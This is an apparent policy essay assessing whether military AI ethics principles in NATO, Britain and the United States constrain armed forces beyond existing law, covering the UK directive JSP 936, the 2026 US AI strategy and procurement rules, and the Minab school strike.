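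In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) offer a way to make NATO's principles more specific. They combine five domains, such as sea and space, with five types of operation and three levels of conflict, which gives 75 contexts. An underwater drone identifying a mine gets noisy data and may have to act at once, so transparency there means showing the operator how confident the system is and building in a fail-safe. A satellite operator usually has hours or days to avoid a collision, enough time for a detailed audit of the system's reasoning. The approach seems sensible, but covering six principles in 75 contexts could require up to 450 pieces of guidance. In *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain*, Meerveld and colleagues (2025) argue that without such guidance, developers and operators don't know what responsible use means in a given operation.

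Schwarz would probably reply that all these methods show whether a team has complied, and that a team can comply and still use AI wrongly. DIU's first question is whether the team has clearly defined its task. A later question, about modelling possible harm, might lead a team to abandon the task, but no question in Dunnmon's summary is directly about whether anyone should do it. A method from Australia's defence science agency is more troubling. As Blanchard and colleagues summarise it, staff fill in an "ethical AI risk matrix" by estimating the risk to "the project objectives" of leaving an ethical issue unaddressed. If staff took this literally, they would count a danger to civilians only if it threatened those objectives.

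The defenders concede much of this. Ekelhof wrote that the principles guide people in considering ethics as part of their own jobs, and were not meant to prescribe right and wrong through a single review. Filler goes further, writing that "ethical conduct in war cannot be reduced to technical compliance". For example, software trained on data from cities might flag ordinary behaviour in the countryside as hostile while working as designed.

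That is consistent with Schwarz's own view, but she and Filler disagree about whether commanders will have time to supply the judgement that the software lacks. Filler argues that they should do much of their judging beforehand, when they decide what a system may attack and within what limits, though in a city this would require a commander to foresee a great deal.

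## What the record shows about constraint

Schwarz and the defenders of the principles agree that the principles help armed forces adopt AI, but disagree about whether they also constrain those forces. Settling this would take a case in which a principle stopped, delayed or changed a system or its use where the law alone would not have done so.

The ethics principles would count as a constraint if, for example, a targeting program passed its legal review but the officer accountable for it refused to sign because the operators didn't understand its limits, and the army kept it out of service until they did. A project that lawyers stopped, or that engineers dropped because it didn't work, wouldn't count.

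*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report on responsible AI from the British Ministry of Defence, names no system that anyone stopped, delayed or changed. This omission proves little, because much of the relevant record is secret and a principle may take effect early and unannounced, when a team adds a safeguard or decides not to propose something. But the ministry wants the public's trust and would have gained from publishing a good example. The remaining evidence is indirect: the powers officials have given themselves to stop a system, and what they did when they wanted to move faster.

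### The Lords inquiry and the government's reply

The House of Lords committee that took Schwarz's evidence published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. It found that the ministry's promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" had not matched reality. For instance, the ministry had said that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee had "not found this yet to be the case". The committee asked the government to explain how it would put the five principles into practice and to have its ethics panel look at AI weapons.

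The Ministry of Defence replied in February 2024 with *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*. It said its priority was "to maximise our military capability" while obeying humanitarian law and its own principles. It again refused to define autonomous weapons, but gave a franker reason than its earlier one, that a definition might go out of date. Officials feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning some weapons. Such a ban might cover systems that could act autonomously but that the armed forces had stopped from doing so, which the ministry said would "clearly be an unacceptable constraint".

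The ministry was objecting there to a ban, not to its own principles. Its argument that the unethical conduct the committee was worried about is "already prohibited under existing legal mechanisms" is more relevant to them. If so, the principles add no constraint, because the law would already block anything they would block. They could still help staff obey the law, which is useful, but their defenders need to show that they constrain conduct beyond what the law does.

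Alongside the refusals in its reply, the ministry accepted that it had "more to do" on openness, agreed to publish the ethics panel's minutes, and promised detailed guidance on the principles early in 2024.

### The 2024 directive

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), dated November 2024, is a directive that ministry staff must follow, and it goes further than the law. Every project needs an ethical risk assessment at the start and a risk rating, which determines who has to approve it. Local managers can approve low-risk projects. The highest-risk projects go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or occasionally to ministers. If the ethical risks are unacceptable, staff must halt development or deployment. They must also withdraw a system already in operation if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, "including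 on ethical grounds".

This duty to halt comes closer to a real constraint than anything in the original list, because it could take a lawful system out of service. But the threshold is high. The ministry's examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already happening, and catastrophic risk.

The approval levels are also easier to get around than they look. Teams rate the risk that remains once their safeguards are "in place and working as intended". A team building targeting software might start with a severe risk, assume that a human check will catch most errors, and rate the remaining risk as moderate. If automation bias makes the check weaker than the team assumed, the senior people who might have questioned that assumption will not have reviewed the project.

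A team that can't meet a requirement may adapt it if the team assesses and manages the extra risk. The ministry also allows trade-offs between ethical risk and military effectiveness. Its covering note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state".

The ministry has no list of unacceptable systems because it believes compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. Officials accept that some concepts may be impossible to deliver ethically, but think it "much more likely" that any given concept could be. Schwarz told the Lords nearly the opposite about autonomous weapons aimed at people. A ministry that presumes a weapon can be delivered ethically will probably try to fix a troubling one before it considers dropping it.

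The directive also weakens the principle of understanding. The ministry concedes that it may be impossible to explain why a machine-learning system made a particular decision, and says, "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." This position is reasonable in that doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they do. But drug trials use patients much like those who will take the drug, and it is much harder to test a military system in conditions like those of a future war.

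One provision addresses Schwarz's worry that operators see the battlefield only through the software. Where AI advises an operator, the team "should" identify other sources of information. In the ministry's directives, "should" means recommended but not compulsory.

### British oversight since 2025

The strategic defence review of June 2025 added to the systems the directive would have to cover. According to Goussac and Boulanin's *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government promised to double investment in autonomous systems. Its digital targeting web, due by 2027, would cut the time between detecting a target and striking it from hours to minutes.

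Four months later the ministry described its work on responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Seventeen of its organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, had each nominated a senior officer to oversee it. These officers submit yearly statements backed by evidence that others can audit, but they don't test or certify systems. All of them reported difficulty finding enough qualified people. The ethics panel had met ten times since 2021, but only four times since September 2023. When the government replied, the panel's chair was the second permanent secretary, who also approves the riskiest projects under the directive, so the panel is fairly close to the decisions it is supposed to challenge.

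The Ministry of Defence reported mostly benefits of speed. It said the directive had let teams "progress AI use cases with greater confidence", and that embedding the policies "helps to accelerate our responsible AI adoption". This fits the undisputed half of Schwarz's argument, that ethics principles help speed up adoption. A report meant to encourage staff would naturally emphasise progress, so the lack of any example of restraint is only weak evidence that the policies don't constrain.

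By autumn 2026 Britain had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who quickly signed agreements on military AI with Ukraine and the United States. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) warned that rapid investment could undermine the security it was meant to provide, and called for mandatory testing and more openness about implementation. The directive already obliged teams to show that their systems met performance targets, so the critics either thought this was too little or couldn't see whether it was happening.

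Iain Overton of the charity Action on Armed Violence made similar complaints. In *Britain's military AI revolution* (2026), he pointed to secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. In November, he criticised the ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* (2026) for failing to record civilian harm. This matters for the principle of human-centricity because officials can predict a system's effects on people before it enters service, but they can't check those predictions without records of who was hurt.

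Ministers also face pressure in the other direction. Another committee of the UK Parliament has urged the ministry to think of AI as "an integral part of how it solves problems". The people at the top of the approval chain keep changing, too. According to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), John Healey, Dan Jarvis and Wes Streeting all served as Defence Secretary that summer.

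### The American principles in 2026

The US principles gained real force in January 2023, when the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Goussac and Boulanin note that the new version required AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2020 principles. It also required senior officials to approve such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. On paper, an official could reject a lawful weapon because nobody could trace how it worked.

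The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, adopted on 9 January put more weight on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for a particular military task. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. The 2020 principles aren't in statute, so the board could presumably waive them.

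One section of the strategy is headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", with the subtitle "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Hegseth bans models with "ideological 'tuning'", which he links to diversity policies, and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy counts responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" to eliminate. That goes a little beyond the text, because Hegseth's list of areas with blockers includes testing and certification, contracting, hiring and "other policies" that slow things down, but not responsible AI by name.

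In June President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It replaced an earlier memorandum on AI in national security and gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.

Neither text mentions the 2020 principles, so neither repeals them. An undated Department of the Air Force web page still lists the Pentagon's plan for applying them, but this is weak evidence that they remain current. How far they bind weapons depends on whether the updated directive keeps the 2023 requirement. Hegseth also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy, which gives them a reason to drop the requirement. Even if they keep it, its reach may be unclear. Tan (2026) observed in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

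Much of the substance of the old principles remains under other names. Trump's memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct it, and holds commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties. It also calls for rigorous testing and standard testing methods. These requirements resemble the principles of reliability and governability, and it is hard to see how officials will meet them while treating testing as a possible blocker.

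### Did the principles get in the way?

Trump blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". If the ethics principles were part of that bureaucracy, their defenders could cite his complaint as evidence that the principles slowed adoption.

Trump and Hegseth don't identify any project that the principles delayed. The bureaucracy they complain about includes security approvals, contracting rules and hiring, all of which can delay a project regardless of the ethics principles. New leaders also tend to call their predecessors' rules a burden whether or not the rules had any effect.

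The other reading is that the principles never constrained much, since Hegseth could set up a board able to waive them without asking Congress. This reading is better supported, as it follows from the strategy itself. The two readings are compatible, because a programme manager who can't waive a rule may have to obey it for years, until a secretary who can waive it decides to. A list of the Barrier Removal Board's waivers would help to settle the matter by showing which requirements had been delaying projects.

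The American change is also a problem for Schwarz's critique. If governments needed lists of principles to make military AI acceptable, an administration in a hurry should have kept advertising them. Instead, Trump and Hegseth stopped mentioning the list while pushing for faster adoption. They kept the word "responsible", however. Trump promised to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" and accused America's competitors of having "little regard for appropriate human oversight", and the White House promised "responsible use" in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). This supports Schwarz's claims about the word more than her claims about the lists.

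### Whether the principles reach contracts

A supplier has little reason to care about a ministry's principles unless they affect what it must deliver. Goussac and Boulanin, who reviewed public documents and interviewed officials, concluded that it "remains difficult to establish" how states apply their commitments when they speed up buying. Contracts may contain terms that outsiders don't see.

The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and fixing systems that the department couldn't use in line with the principles. The last provision would have made suppliers responsible for making their systems compatible with the principles. In 2026, Hegseth ordered standard language in which suppliers promise to allow "any lawful use". A contract could include both, but the newer clause prevents suppliers from refusing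 uses that are legal but objectionable, which are exactly the cases where a principle might matter. The department can still refuse such uses itself.

In February 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, whose AI the US military had built into its operations, objected that current systems weren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the government disagreed. The British trade body techUK wrote in *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* that there was "no shared basis for resolving that disagreement". The Pentagon had by then been committed to reliable AI for six years, and its reliability principle should have supplied that basis. In June Trump ordered agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company could block or disable an AI system that the military depends on.

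Deadlines can also leave too little time for the checks. Under the Replicator initiative of 2023, the Pentagon set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, and officials said it would follow the principles. Goussac and Boulanin found it unclear how anyone could carry out the guidance in that time.

Britain's 2024 procurement model limits digital programmes to three years and doesn't explain how the commitment to responsible AI fits in. The Ministry of Defence's own organisations reported a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms". CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* says the UK still has no separate route for buying AI, although a model that tested well can fail six months into use as conditions change. JSP 936, which sets rules for applying the original lists of principles, repeats their vaguest word when it requires teams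 to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate".

The ministry's "AI Model Arena", a pilot launched in November 2025, looks more useful. It compares suppliers' models against the ministry's own benchmarks for reliability, robustness and security. If buyers rejected a model for scoring badly, the supplier would have lost a sale because of a principle.

### The strike on a school in Minab

During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, an American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The strike allegedly relied on outdated data. Cole and Wilkinson write that an algorithm reportedly identified the target and that the people overseeing it missed the error. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

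Even if the press accounts are right, the strike is a poor test of whether principles add anything to the law, because the legal duty to take precautions already includes checking what a target is. Cole and Wilkinson report that a UN fact-finding mission sees "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a potential war crime. If it was, the law prohibited the attack, and neither the law nor the principles prevented it.

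The accounts also don't show that AI was the deciding factor. Armed forces were hitting the wrong buildings because of old information long before they had targeting software. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps. Any strikes that the principles did prevent in Iran would be missing from the record, because reports cover only the strikes that took place.

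The strike counts against the more hopeful claim that adopting principles and training people to apply them is enough to catch this kind of error. The Pentagon had been committed to reliable and traceable AI since 2020. If the people overseeing the algorithm missed its error, those commitments didn't help them catch it.

The principle of traceability can still be useful. If the department followed it, investigators should be able to find out how old the information was, what the software showed and who approved the target. If they can, the principle will have helped to hold someone to account, though only after the event.
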